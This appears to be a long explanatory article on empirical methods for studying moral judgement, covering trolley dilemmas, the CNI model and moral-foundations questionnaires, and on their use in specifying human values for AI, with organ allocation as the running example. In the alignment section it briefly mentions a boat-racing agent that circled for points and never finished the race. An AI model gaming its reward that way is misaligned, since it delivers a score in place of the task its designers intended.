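# Empirical methods for studying human moral judgement, and their use in specifying human values for AI

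## What would it mean to specify human values, and why study moral judgement to do it?

A moral judgement is a person's verdict that an act, a person or a policy is right, wrong, permissible or blameworthy. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists study these verdicts empirically by asking people what is permissible in hard cases, giving them questionnaires, observing their behaviour and recording their brain activity. The research began as an attempt to explain how people think about right and wrong, and it is now also used in artificial intelligence (AI). Anyone who builds a system that makes decisions about people needs a value specification, which is a statement of what the system should aim at or respect, in a form that can guide its training or behaviour. Evidence about how people make moral judgements is one obvious source for it.

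Suppose a hospital wants software that ranks transplant patients acceptably. Nobody can write the program until someone says what "acceptably" means. Britain faced the question in 2018, when it began to offer livers from deceased donors to adults on a single national list. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the aim was to place each liver with the patient most likely to benefit, and so to gain more years of life and reduce deaths on the waiting list. But "benefit" needs a definition too, and NHS Blood and Transplant supplied one, the Transplant Benefit Score:

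score = estimated survival over five years with this liver − estimated survival over five years on the waiting list

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer of a liver. Allen, Taylor and colleagues simulated this rule and two alternatives in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Ranking patients only by survival without a transplant favours whoever will die soonest, ranking them only by survival after a transplant favours whoever will do best with the organ, and the score, which combines the two, favours whoever gains most from it. A reasonable person could call any of the three rules acceptable.

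Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* why the five-year limit mattered so much. Most groups of patients can expect to live about four and a half of the next five years with a new liver. A patient of thirty who would live two and a half of those years without one therefore scores 2, while a patient of sixty-five who would live only half a year scores 4. The older patient gets the offer, although the younger one might have lived for decades with the organ. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than those over 60. The developers had chosen five years because data for longer periods were not readily available. A patient group had objected to the limit in 2015, before the scheme began.

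Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme still saves more lives than the system it replaced. But they note that the survival figure with a transplant hardly varies, so the subtraction mostly reflects how soon a patient would die without one. The designers meant to rank people by benefit, and the rule ranks them largely by need. Some designers choose need openly. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes an American proposal to rank heart patients by medical urgency, which moved 67 percent of recipients down the order when researchers applied it to past matches. Who waits and who dies waiting depends on choices like these, though the length of a follow-up period does not look like a moral choice to the person setting it.

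### Judgements, preferences, values and behaviour

The proposal that the software should follow human values is ambiguous, because "human values" can mean several things that researchers measure separately. A moral judgement is a verdict, as above. A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another for any reason, including a selfish one. A value is a more general and lasting standard, such as fairness or the relief of suffering, by which a person or a community counts things as good or bad. Behaviour is what people actually do.

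A person's values, moral judgements, preferences and behaviour can conflict. Suppose a woman's father needs a liver. She values fairness and judges it wrong for a hospital to move anyone ahead of sicker patients. But she would much prefer that her father get the next organ, and when she learns that an old friend works on the transplant team, she calls the friend to ask for help. Software that learned from the call would learn favouritism, while software that learned from her stated judgement would leave her father where he was on the list.

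Institutions show the same gap. When American officials worked out the priorities implicit in their existing lung policy, they found that the distance between donor and recipient carried 81 percent of the weight, according to a presentation from Optum Health Education (2022). But *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that when the transplant community compared priorities for kidneys directly, it ranked medical urgency first and distance last. The organs differ, and the old lung policy may owe more to the difficulty of moving lungs than to any belief about who deserves them. It is hard to infer values from conduct because the same conduct can have different reasons behind it.

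### Forms that a specification can take

Numerical weights are the most explicit form. The designer lists the attributes that matter, scores each patient on each attribute, and adds up the results:

priority = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Each *a* is a patient's score on one attribute, and each *w* is the importance of that attribute. If a hospital gives urgency a weight of 0.4 and nearness a weight of 0.1, it treats one point of urgency as worth four points of nearness. Weimer, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes how the newer American proposals combine five goals in this way: saving the sickest first, long-term survival, access for patients who are medically hard to match, access for groups such as children and former living donors, and efficient placement.

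Assigning weights makes trade-offs visible, so people can argue about them, but it also favours whatever is easy to count. Narayanan and colleagues observe that no committee would want to set the size of a penalty for patients who drank, so considerations of desert tend to drop out, even if nobody has decided that they should. Eckersley, of the Partnership on AI, raises a deeper difficulty that better arithmetic may not remove. Philosophers have proved impossibility theorems which appear to show that every formal ranking of outcomes for a population violates some strong ethical intuition.

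A designer can instead supply cases marked with the approved answer and let a program learn the pattern. This suits judgements that people make easily but explain badly. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, found that language models departed from human priorities when choosing kidney recipients, and that further training on a few examples often brought them closer. Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) reports that chatbots still differ from doctors, deciding faster and more confidently but with less nuance. The drawback of learning from examples is that the rule is hidden in the trained model, along with any mistakes the labellers shared.

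Anyone can read and dispute a written principle, by contrast, but it can be hard to apply. Under John Stuart Mill's Harm Principle, for example, people should be free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. Giving a liver to one patient means withholding it from another, and it is unclear from the principle whether withholding counts as harm.

Finally, a specification can set out a process for asking people and leave the content to them. In 2025 the health service reviewed the British liver scheme, and the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), from a group of patient organisations, asked for changes to address the concern about age. The process must also specify whom to ask, and that choice can matter as much as any weight. Of the 431 people in the kidney exercise,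 65 percent were professionals in transplant hospitals, 10 percent were patients and about 1 percent came from the general public. Larkin therefore also gives results that count six groups equally, and warns the committee that the exercise "is not a public opinion survey". The exercise used one form of specification to produce another. Participants compared attributes two at a time, on a scale from 1 for equal importance to 9 for extreme importance, and the organisers converted the answers into weights.

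### What should an AI system align with?

A hospital that has settled on a form still has to decide what the specification should capture. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), written at the AI company DeepMind, gives the clearest account of the options. In this field, "alignment" means making an AI system pursue what it ought to pursue, and Gabriel shows that people who use the word have had quite different targets in mind.

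The simplest target is for the system to do what it is told, but following instructions literally can produce results nobody wanted. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and so did programmers who trained a system to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. It circled for points and never finished the race. A system that followed expressed intentions would act on what the speaker meant. If a hospital asked for the greatest five-year benefit, the system would allow for the hospital probably caring about the sixth year as well. However, intentions can still rest on false beliefs or aim at harm.

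Revealed preferences are those that a person's behaviour shows. Their advantage is that a machine can observe them, but many different sets of goals would explain the same behaviour, so inferring goals from it is unreliable without strong assumptions about how rational people are. The data also seldom include emergencies, where guidance matters most. Gabriel's moral objections are more serious. People want things that harm them, and some want others to suffer. People who have had few opportunities may also learn to want little, so a system that served their preferences faithfully would help to keep them deprived.

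One fix is to use informed preferences, which are what a person would want if they were rational and knew the facts. This removes errors of information and reasoning, but David Hume held that a perfectly informed and logical person could still have cruel aims. Another fix is to aim at people's interests, which include health, security, education, social relationships and whatever else makes a life go well. Gabriel thinks that people disagree less about these than about what it is rational to want. But identifying interests does not settle conflicts between them, since both patients have an interest in the liver. A society might even have a collective interest in punishing an innocent scapegoat to prevent a riot, but doing so would be wrong.

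Gabriel favours the last target, values, under which the system does what it morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society. These moral principles can allow the system to follow instructions and preferences within limits, and they can include rights, justice and animal welfare. Choosing this target still leaves open which principles to use and who may choose them. Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, without waiting for a proof of the true moral theory.

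### The case for asking psychologists

Gabriel argues that, whether or not objective moral facts exist, an AI system can in practice align only with somebody's beliefs about value. Researchers can study empirically what those beliefs are, how stable they are and how widely people share them.

Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made a more radical case for psychology. Researchers had proposed machines that keep a pool of candidate utility functions (rules that assign a number to every outcome) and act on a weighted average of them. In *Desiderata for a model of human values*, Sotala (2015) pointed out that this approach provides no criterion for judging whether any candidate is correct. A year later, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) argued that nobody had adequately defined human values and that preference, the usual stand-in, was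 inadequate.

Economists treat a preference as a black box that takes in a situation and outputs a choice. Sotala's best counterexample is a task in which a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and receives the treats from the tray they do *not* point to. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five, even though they understand the rule. An observer who inferred their values from their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Adults' choices can mislead in similar ways. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it, and the brain processes behind wanting something are distinct from those behind liking it.

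A black box also doesn't help when the world changes. American law once held that a landowner owned the air above the land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Landowners lost little, and the public gained air travel. We need to know why people cared about owning the air to see that this revision was sensible, and a list of their earlier choices does not include those reasons.

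Sotala's own proposal borrows from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. A value function gives each situation a number that reflects the future rewards the agent can expect from it. On this account, human values are concepts that group situations in which people have found reward before, and people then come to value those situations for their own sake. The brain stores part of this information as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that a concept carries.

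The proposal is a conjecture, as Sotala says, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. After separating wanting from liking, Sotala gives priority to liking, on the intuition that what people enjoy matters more than what they merely crave. That intuition may well be right, but it is a weak point in the proposal because no brain experiment established it.

The obvious objection to this enterprise is that how people judge does not settle what is right. As Gabriel puts it, "people could be mistaken". If a survey found that most people would send heavy drinkers to the back of the queue, the drinkers would still be entitled to ask for a reason. Some psychologists and lawyers believe that such mistakes are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology* cites Jonathan Baron and Cass Sunstein for the view that the biases found in research on reasoning also pervade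 everyday ethical thought.

The objection is decisive against turning survey results directly into rules. It is much weaker against a more modest use, which treats judgements as data for testing moral theories and may discount a judgement that proves to rest on a bias. A developer who ignores the evidence still relies on human judgement, but on a very small sample of it.

### Reliability, validity and the methods

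Data of this kind are only as good as the measurements behind them. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. Validity is the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms, then 76, then 67 within a minute is unreliable. If it shows 70 every time, it is reliable, and if 70 is correct, it is also a valid measure of weight, though still a poor measure of fitness.

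The liver score has the same defect. The same medical data produce the same score every time, but a five-year figure is not a valid measure of how much life a transplant adds. Validity is harder to establish in moral psychology than in either example, because a measure of someone's concern with fairness can't be checked against a physical standard, as a scale can be checked against a standard kilogram. Researchers have to argue for validity indirectly, for instance by checking whether people's answers predict their conduct or agree with other measures of the same thing.

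Researchers use five main kinds of method to study moral judgement. In dilemma studies, people judge a hard case, often a sacrificial dilemma, in which harming one person would prevent greater harm to others. In questionnaires, people rate how far they agree with general moral statements, or how much considerations such as loyalty or suffering count in their judgements. In choice experiments, people pick between options whose features vary, so that researchers can estimate the weight of each feature. In behavioural studies, researchers record what people do when their own or someone else's money or comfort is at stake. In brain studies, researchers look for the processes behind a judgement, commonly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity.

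## What do answers to moral dilemmas show?

A runaway trolley is heading towards five people on the track. In the switch case, a bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track beside a large man, and the only way to save the five is to push him off so that his body stops the trolley. Most people accept pulling the lever and reject pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five. According to the review *Moral judgment as information processing* (2015), this pair of cases inspired one of the best-known theories of moral judgement.

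Psychologists call accepting the harm in such a case a utilitarian response, and rejecting it a deontological response. The names come from moral philosophy, where utilitarians judge acts by the total welfare they produce, and deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they produce more welfare. In this research, the names describe people's answers, whatever their reasons. A person who would push the man doesn't necessarily believe in utilitarianism, and may just have little aversion to harming people.

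If people cared only about the number of survivors, they would answer both cases alike. The number still matters to them, though. *Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* (2015) found that participants were more willing to act in both cases when doing so would save more lives. On the footbridge, the bystander uses bodily force and the man's death is the means of saving the others, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect. Greene and colleagues separated these features in modified versions of the story. People found the harm least acceptable when the agent both intended it and used personal force, as Gawronski and Ng (2024) report in *Beyond Trolleyology*.

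### Fast and slow thinking

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, proposed that the two answers come from different kinds of thinking. According to his dual-process theory, the idea of harming someone with one's own hands triggers a fast, automatic emotional reaction against it, while adding up lives takes slow, deliberate reasoning. Pulling the lever arouses little emotion, so people judge by the number of lives saved. In the footbridge case, the emotional reaction usually overrides that reasoning.

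This is a hypothesis about how people think, and the answers alone can't confirm it, although Greene also cites brain scans in support. It predicts that anything that interferes with slow thinking should reduce utilitarian responses. Some experiments with time limits found this effect, but others did not. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016) reports two studies that hurried people or gave them a second mental task while they judged, and neither treatment affected their moral judgements.

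Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people to answer the same dilemma twice, first under a deadline while holding other information in memory, and then after as much thought as they liked. Most of those who finished with the utilitarian response had also given it at the start, so they had not needed slow reasoning to find it. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, studied people who reject the utilitarian response. If these people never consider how many lives are at stake, a dilemma in which refusing to cause harm leads to more deaths should feel no different from one in which it does not. Białek and De Neys concluded that these people do sense the difference, and that they too grasp the utilitarian side of the dilemma intuitively.

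Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, objects to pairing utilitarian judgements with effortful reasoning and deontological judgements with intuition. In the standard dilemmas the utilitarian response is also the counterintuitive one, so any sign of effort may come from resisting an intuition rather than from utilitarian reasoning. In other cases the deontological response is the counterintuitive one. For example, most people would find it obvious that one may tell a small lie to spare someone serious harm, so a person who gives the deontological response and refuses to lie has to work against intuition.

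Greene's theory may still describe some people in some cases, but the evidence doesn't support treating utilitarian responses as considered judgements and refusals as reflexes. A designer who took the theory as settled might do this, and so give refusals less weight.

### Separating concern for outcomes from refusal to harm

A utilitarian response to a dilemma, such as accepting pushing the man, can come from strong concern for outcomes or from weak aversion to causing harm, and one answer to one dilemma isn't enough to tell which. So if a survey finds that one group accepts pushing the man more often than another, the first group may not care more about saving lives. For example, people high in psychopathy, a trait that involves callousness and a lack of remorse, accept such harms more often. They seem unlikely to have an unusual concern for the general welfare, and Gawronski and Ng think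 it more likely that they mind causing harm less.

Conway and Gawronski (2013) adapted process dissociation, a technique from memory research, to deal with this. Their version compares two kinds of dilemma. In one kind, the harm maximises welfare, so concern for outcomes favours it and aversion to harm opposes it. *The impact of adolescent clinical depression and depressive symptoms on moral thinking* (2025), which used ten dilemmas of each kind, gives the example of smothering a crying baby to save a group of people from being killed. In the other kind, the harm makes things worse overall, so both considerations oppose it. This would be the case if the group faced only a night in a cell if discovered.

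The method assumes that concern for outcomes settles the answer with probability U. When it does not, aversion to harm settles it with probability D. When neither does, the person accepts the harm. A person can therefore reject a harm that does not maximise welfare for either reason, but can reject a harm that does maximise welfare only out of aversion:

p(reject harm | harm does not maximise welfare) = U + (1 − U) × D

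p(reject harm | harm maximises welfare) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves U, and dividing the second line by (1 − U) leaves D:

U = p(reject harm | harm does not maximise welfare) − p(reject harm | harm maximises welfare)

D = p(reject harm | harm maximises welfare) / (1 − U)

If someone rejects 80 percent of the harms that do not maximise welfare and 50 percent of those that do, then U = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and D = 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71. A second person might also reject 50 percent of the harms that maximise welfare, but only 55 percent of the others, which gives U = 0.05 and D = 0.53. Ordinary trolley questions would show no difference between these two people, but the second seems to care less both about outcomes and about doing harm.

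Not everyone agrees that two scores are necessary. Laakasuo and Sundvall (2016), in *Are Utilitarian/Deontological Preferences Unidimensional?*, gave Finnish volunteers twelve widely used dilemmas and found that a single underlying factor accounted well for the answers. But all twelve offer a utilitarian reason for the harm, so concern for outcomes and aversion to harm always favour opposite answers. The answers can therefore show only the balance between the two. The twelve dilemmas form a coherent scale, but it is still unclear what the scale measures.

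### The CNI model

Process dissociation has its own limitation, because the harm in all its dilemmas comes from acting. A person who dislikes intervening in anything will therefore get a high D. If the man on the footbridge were already falling and would stop the trolley unless someone grabbed his arm, a person who wants to protect him from harm should grab it, but a person who prefers not to intervene would do nothing, as in the original dilemma.

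Gawronski and colleagues (2017) therefore built a model with three quantities: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Estimating them requires four versions of every story. In one story, a foreign student has caught a contagious virus, and the participant plays the director of the hospital. In two versions, the only drug that would stop the virus from spreading would kill her. In the other two, she will die unless the director sends her home for treatment, which might spread the virus. Within each pair, the virus kills children and old people in one version and gives them stomach cramps in the other. The shares in the last column below are invented to show how the calculation works.

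| Action | Danger to others | Better outcome | Norm | Share who act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the fatal drug | Death | Act | Do not act | 0.44 |
| Give the fatal drug | Cramps | Do not act | Do not act | 0.14 |
| Send her home | Cramps | Act | Act | 0.79 |
| Send her home | Death | Do not act | Act | 0.49 |

In the model, a person follows the better outcome with probability C. If they don't, they follow the norm with probability N. If they do neither, they do nothing with probability I and otherwise act, whatever the story. The share who give the drug should then be C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) when the virus is deadly, and only (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) when it causes cramps. Subtracting the second share from the first gives C = 0.44 − 0.14 = 0.30.

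The second and fourth rows have the same better outcome but opposite norms. Their difference, 0.49 − 0.14 = 0.35, equals (1 − C) × N, so N is 0.50. The remaining 0.35 of answers follow neither outcomes nor norms, with 0.14 favouring acting and 0.21 favouring doing nothing. I is therefore 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.60, a mild preference for inaction, since 0.50 would be neutral. Real answers don't fit exactly, so researchers use the values that come closest to all four shares.

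Measuring the extra quantities changed some conclusions. Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies with 16,532 participants and found that psychopathy correlated with much weaker sensitivity to norms (−0.45) and slightly weaker sensitivity to consequences (−0.15). On this evidence, people high in psychopathy are if anything less utilitarian than others. Reflection correlated with slightly greater sensitivity to consequences (0.08), as Greene would expect, but also with greater sensitivity to norms (0.12), which his theory does not explain. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023) reports experiments that also support the link between reflection and norms. The model also offers an explanation for why people answer the switch and footbridge cases differently. Among 702 Polish participants, sensitivity to consequences influenced answers to the switch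 case more than answers to the footbridge case, while the reverse was true of sensitivity to norms.

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, doubted that the stories measure what their labels suggest, because participants often disagreed with the researchers about which norm applied or which outcome was worse. For example, a participant might believe that a hospital director has a strict duty not to spread a virus. If she answers that the student should stay in quarantine, her answer counts in the model as departing from the norm, although she thinks she is following one.

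In a rejoinder with the same main title, Baron and Goodwin (2021) also objected that the model relies on "perverse" responses, which go against both outcomes and norms. In the table, the clearest evidence about I comes from the 0.14 of respondents who would kill the student to prevent cramps and the 0.21 who would let her die rather than risk cramps. People may give such answers because they read an ambiguous story differently. Baron and Goodwin suggest that psychopathy, too, could affect how people read the stories rather than what they care about.

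Gawronski and colleagues replied in 2020 that the critics had misunderstood the model. They said it describes whether answers fit a pattern and does not imply that people consciously think about norms or consequences. Critics had also claimed that reversing the order of C and N in the calculation would reverse the results, but the findings held when Gawronski's group reanalysed the original data that way. Gawronski and Ng object to calling participants' answers perverse, but they concede that the model cannot produce usable estimates for someone whose answers always follow outcomes or always follow norms. The original set of 24 dilemmas is also too small to score individuals reliably, according to *CAN Algorithm* (2021), though a set of 48 now exists.

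The reply defends the model as a description of behaviour, but it is less help to anyone writing a value specification, who needs to know what people care about. If participants disagree with researchers about which outcome is worse, a low C may reflect that disagreement rather than indifference to outcomes. Both methods are most safely used as a warning that groups with the same trolley answers can differ, and that groups with different answers may not differ in the way they seem to.

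### Dilemmas with a middle option

The dilemmas so far have offered only two choices, but many real decisions allow something in between. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 American adults how a country should end a war it is certain to win. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and so save soldiers on both sides. In one version, 6 million soldiers would die without bombing. Each million civilians killed would save 1.5 million soldiers, so almost no soldiers would die if the country killed 4 million civilians.

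Each participant judged 21 such scenarios with different numbers. They judged all 21 once when neither group had wanted the war, and once when either the soldiers had volunteered or the civilians had supported it. 71 percent of participants chose to kill some of the civilians and save some of the soldiers in at least one of these two rounds. These participants took a middle option 58 percent of the time when there was one. This is strong evidence against Cushman and Greene's earlier speculation that the emotional prohibition on harm is "non-negotiable", so that people could only choose between the extremes.

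The compromises were also consistent with one another. If someone picks plan A when plan B is available, and later picks B when A is available, the choices conflict unless the person thinks the plans equally good. Economists test for such conflicts with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, which detects even those that appear only across a long chain of choices. Random answers to the 21 scenarios typically produced 61 violations of the axiom. In the basic story, 59 percent of the people who compromised had none.

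Guzmán and colleagues infer that the mind contains a moral trade-off system that gives each kind of life a weight, ranks the available options by how right they are and produces the best one as an intuition. They argue that conscious reasoning could not achieve this consistency, because a person would have to keep track of hundreds of earlier comparisons. The argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who always went halfway between the extremes would also pass the test without remembering anything, at least with finely graded options. Not everyone can have followed this rule, since on average participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But participants may have followed other simple rules, and the experiment used one dilemma with one online sample.

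Greene answered that his theory does not rule out compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) respond in *Reply to Greene* that he has not addressed their main point, that the theory cannot produce compromises as consistent as these. Whichever side is right about the mechanism, people offered a middle course often take it, so a designer who asks only all-or-nothing questions will make the public look more divided between absolute rules than it is.

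The experiment also estimated how much weight people gave to civilians, on a scale where 0.5 means equal concern for soldiers and civilians. In the basic story, where neither group had wanted the war, the average answers gave civilians a weight of 0.61. The weight rose to 0.80 when a sentence was added saying the soldiers had volunteered, and fell to 0.49 when the added sentence said the civilians had supported the war. For the war with 6 million soldiers and 4 million civilians at risk, the fitted formula implies sparing about 2.0 million civilians in the basic story, 2.9 million if the soldiers were volunteers and 1.6 million if the civilians were supporters.

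### Other countries and other wordings

Most of these participants were American or European, so the trolley pattern may not hold elsewhere. Bago and colleagues (2022) tested it in 45 countries on every inhabited continent. Gawronski and Ng report that people in all 45 accepted the sacrifice more readily in the switch case than in the footbridge case. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, had already collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas and found the same ranking of the dilemmas in every country.

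However, countries differ a good deal in how willing people are to accept a sacrifice at all. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) notes that acceptance in the 42-country study was significantly lower in Eastern countries than in Western ones, and describes the results of Bago and colleagues as broadly consistent with this. The reason is less clear. Two comparisons using the CNI model found that Japanese participants had a stronger preference for inaction than Americans, but the results for norms and consequences were inconsistent. A low rate of acceptance might therefore show that people give less weight to the greater good, or only that they are reluctant to intervene. An AI system that had to respect local values would need to treat these two possibilities differently.

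The wording of the question can also have hidden effects. Researchers can ask for a moral judgement ("Is it acceptable to do this?") or a decision ("Would you do this?"). Gawronski and Ng pooled the CNI studies that compared the two questions and found that people deciding what to do were less sensitive to norms (−0.15) and more inclined towards inaction (0.22). In an ordinary trolley case these effects oppose each other, because weaker sensitivity to norms makes people more likely to push the man, while a stronger preference for inaction makes them less likely to. A researcher who looked only at the overall answer could easily conclude that the wording made no difference.

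Some effects of wording are reasonable. When researchers changed "will" to "might" in descriptions of what would happen, participants became less sensitive to consequences, as expected if people discount uncertain benefits. Other effects have shrunk with more evidence. Several studies suggested that people give more utilitarian responses when they read a dilemma in a foreign language, but the pooled effect was very small and appeared only in dilemmas with direct contact, such as the footbridge dilemma. In the CNI studies it was close to zero.

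The order of the cases can also change the answers. *Order Effects in Moral Judgment* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012) found that people are less willing to accept an action such as pulling the lever if they have just judged one such as pushing the man. Judging the lever first has little effect on their view of the push. Researchers usually deal with this by shuffling the cases, as Guzmán and colleagues did with their scenarios. Shuffling stops the order from favouring one case over another in the averages, but the order each person sees can still affect their answers. If a committee judged its cases in a fixed order and wrote its verdicts into a specification, that order could affect what the specification says.

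### What dilemmas can contribute to a specification

Dilemma studies are good for isolating the effect of one feature of an act. If two stories differ only in whether the victims consented, and people answer them differently, consent affects their verdicts. *Early ethics* (2026) describes three principles that some theorists regard as innate: harm is worse when caused by action rather than omission, with physical contact rather than without it, and as a means rather than as a side effect. The experiments above also examine the number of lives at stake, the certainty of the outcome and the willingness of the people at risk.

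A hospital could use such a list to check a draft rule for gaps. For example, a rule that counted only years of life would treat removing a liver from a healthy person as equivalent to failing to give a patient a liver, if the same number of years were lost. Hardly anyone would accept that, and the dilemma studies help identify what the rule has missed. They do not show that every feature on the list belongs in the rule. Physical contact influences people's answers, but few would defend it as a reason for letting four more people die. The hospital would have to decide whether to treat that influence as a moral insight or a bias.

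The weights apply to new situations much less reliably than the features do. Guzmán and colleagues obtained a weight of 0.61 for civilians from Americans imagining a war. Changing one detail moved it to 0.80, even though the same people gave both sets of answers in one fifteen-minute session. A designer should not use either figure to program an ambulance service. The classic dilemmas also leave out much of what makes ordinary decisions hard, such as doubt about what will happen, existing promises and relationships, and the chance to look for another option. Answers to these dilemmas give a designer good reason to include consent in a specification, but the designer would have to ask people about ambulance decisions to find out how much difference consent should make to them.

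## What do questionnaires about moral values measure?

Trolley dilemmas can show whether force or the number of deaths affects a verdict, but they don't cover patriotism, obedience to parents or chastity, which many people regard as moral matters. Psychologists usually study how much people care about these things by asking them. The best-known questionnaire is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which researchers have used in hundreds of studies. It is based on moral foundations theory, which holds that people everywhere are born with a small number of moral concerns and that each culture builds on them differently.

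The original MFQ, which Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and others published in 2011, covers five of these concerns, or "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It has 30 items. For half of them, participants rate how relevant a consideration is to deciding whether something is right or wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. For the other half, they rate how much they agree with a statement, such as that people should not do disgusting things even if they harm nobody.

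### From items to a score

Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) describe in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* how they built a revised version, the MFQ-2. They began with definitions. Critics had pointed out that "fairness" covered both the idea that everyone should get the same and the idea that people should get what they have earned, so the team replaced it with equality and proportionality. They then wrote 116 statements and tested them on 840 people in India and the United States. They cut the list to 90 after this test, and to 71, 50 and finally 36 over three more rounds, leaving six statements for each foundation. They dropped statements that almost everyone answered in the same way, statements that repeated others, and statements whose answers did not correlate with answers to the rest of their group.

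Researchers find out which answers go together by factor analysis. The method assumes that people's answers to several items are correlated because they depend on something the researcher cannot observe directly, called a factor:

answer = intercept + loading × factor + error

The factor here might be how much a person values equality. The loading is how strongly an item depends on it, usually from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The intercept is the answer expected from someone at the zero point of the factor, and the error is everything else that affects the answer. If two items depend only on the same factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings. Two MFQ-2 statements about everyone having the same amount of money have loadings of 0.88 and 0.81 on equality, so their correlation should be about 0.71. A statement that colleagues should share rewards equally even if some worked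 harder has a loading of only 0.38, which implies a correlation of about 0.33 with the first money statement. The analysis starts with the correlations among all the items and finds the loadings that best reproduce them.

A person's score for a foundation is the average of six answers, each from 1 to 5. Every item counts equally, whatever its loading. For example, agreeing that a sports team draws its strength from its members' loyalty to one another raises a person's loyalty score, even though that item has a loading of 0.10 on loyalty and 0.36 on authority.

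The researcher also has to name the factor, and the name can be misleading. In the MFQ-2, the purity factor seems to be mostly about sex. The items about chastity and virginity have loadings of 0.84 and 0.79, while the other four, which include items about bad language and natural medicines, have loadings between 0.21 and 0.48.

### The items decide which values can appear

Other questionnaires start from other ideas of what morality is.

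| Questionnaire | What it covers | What participants rate |
|---|---|---|
| MFQ | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity | Relevance of considerations, agreement with statements |
| MFQ-2 | Care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority, purity | How well statements describe them |
| Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire | Family, group loyalty, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness, property | Relevance of considerations, agreement with statements |
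| Oxford Utilitarianism Scale | Impartial concern for everyone's welfare, willingness to harm some people to help more | Agreement with statements |
| Schwartz Values Survey | Ten personal values, including benevolence and tradition | Importance in their own lives |

In *Mapping morality with a compass*, Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa (2019) treat morality as a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They identify seven such problems using game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do, and give each problem its own scale. For example, two people who want the same object can avoid a fight by leaving it with whoever had it first. They argue that this is why people regard respect for property as good.

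Kahane and colleagues published a narrower questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, in 2018. It separately measures two attitudes that utilitarianism combines. One is that people should help strangers as readily as those close to them, and the other is that they may harm a few people to help many. Sacrificial dilemmas mainly capture the second attitude, so they would miss the first in someone who gives most of her income to distant strangers but would never push a man off a footbridge to save others.

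Schwartz's survey covers more than moral values. Participants rate values such as success alongside social justice, so a high rating may reflect an ambition rather than a moral judgement.

The choice of items affects which moral views a questionnaire detects. Suppose a woman believes firmly in property rights and disapproves of sex before marriage. The original MFQ has only one item about property, which states that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot while poor children inherit nothing. She would disagree, which would lower her fairness score. On the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire, her views about theft and ownership would give her a high property score. Her view of sex would raise her purity score on the MFQ-2, but the cooperation questionnaire has no separate scale for such views, because Curry and colleagues think people moralise impure behaviour only when it affects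 others. Factor analysis would not reveal either gap, since it can only group answers to the items a questionnaire includes.

For the same reason, factor analysis is a weaker test of these theories than it seems. Curry and colleagues predict that care will not form a distinct moral domain, because it is not tied to one type of cooperation. In the MFQ-2, the six care items form a tight group, with loadings from 0.64 to 0.74. But most are variations on the statement that one should feel compassion for people who suffer, and people would probably answer such similar statements alike whichever theory was true. *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* reports that the original data for the cooperation questionnaire fitted the seven domains well only for the half that asks about relevance.

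### When can scores from two countries be compared?

Participants in Egypt averaged 4.19 for purity on the MFQ-2, and participants in Ireland averaged 2.51. This is evidence of different values only if the questionnaire works the same way in both countries, a property called measurement invariance. Psychologists test for it at three levels.

The most basic level requires the same items to depend on the same factors in each group. Otherwise the scores measure different things, like readings from a thermometer and a barometer. Atari and two colleagues compared Iranians and Americans on the original MFQ and found that its five-factor structure did not hold across the two countries. They also had trouble translating some items, including one about calling acts wrong because they are "unnatural".

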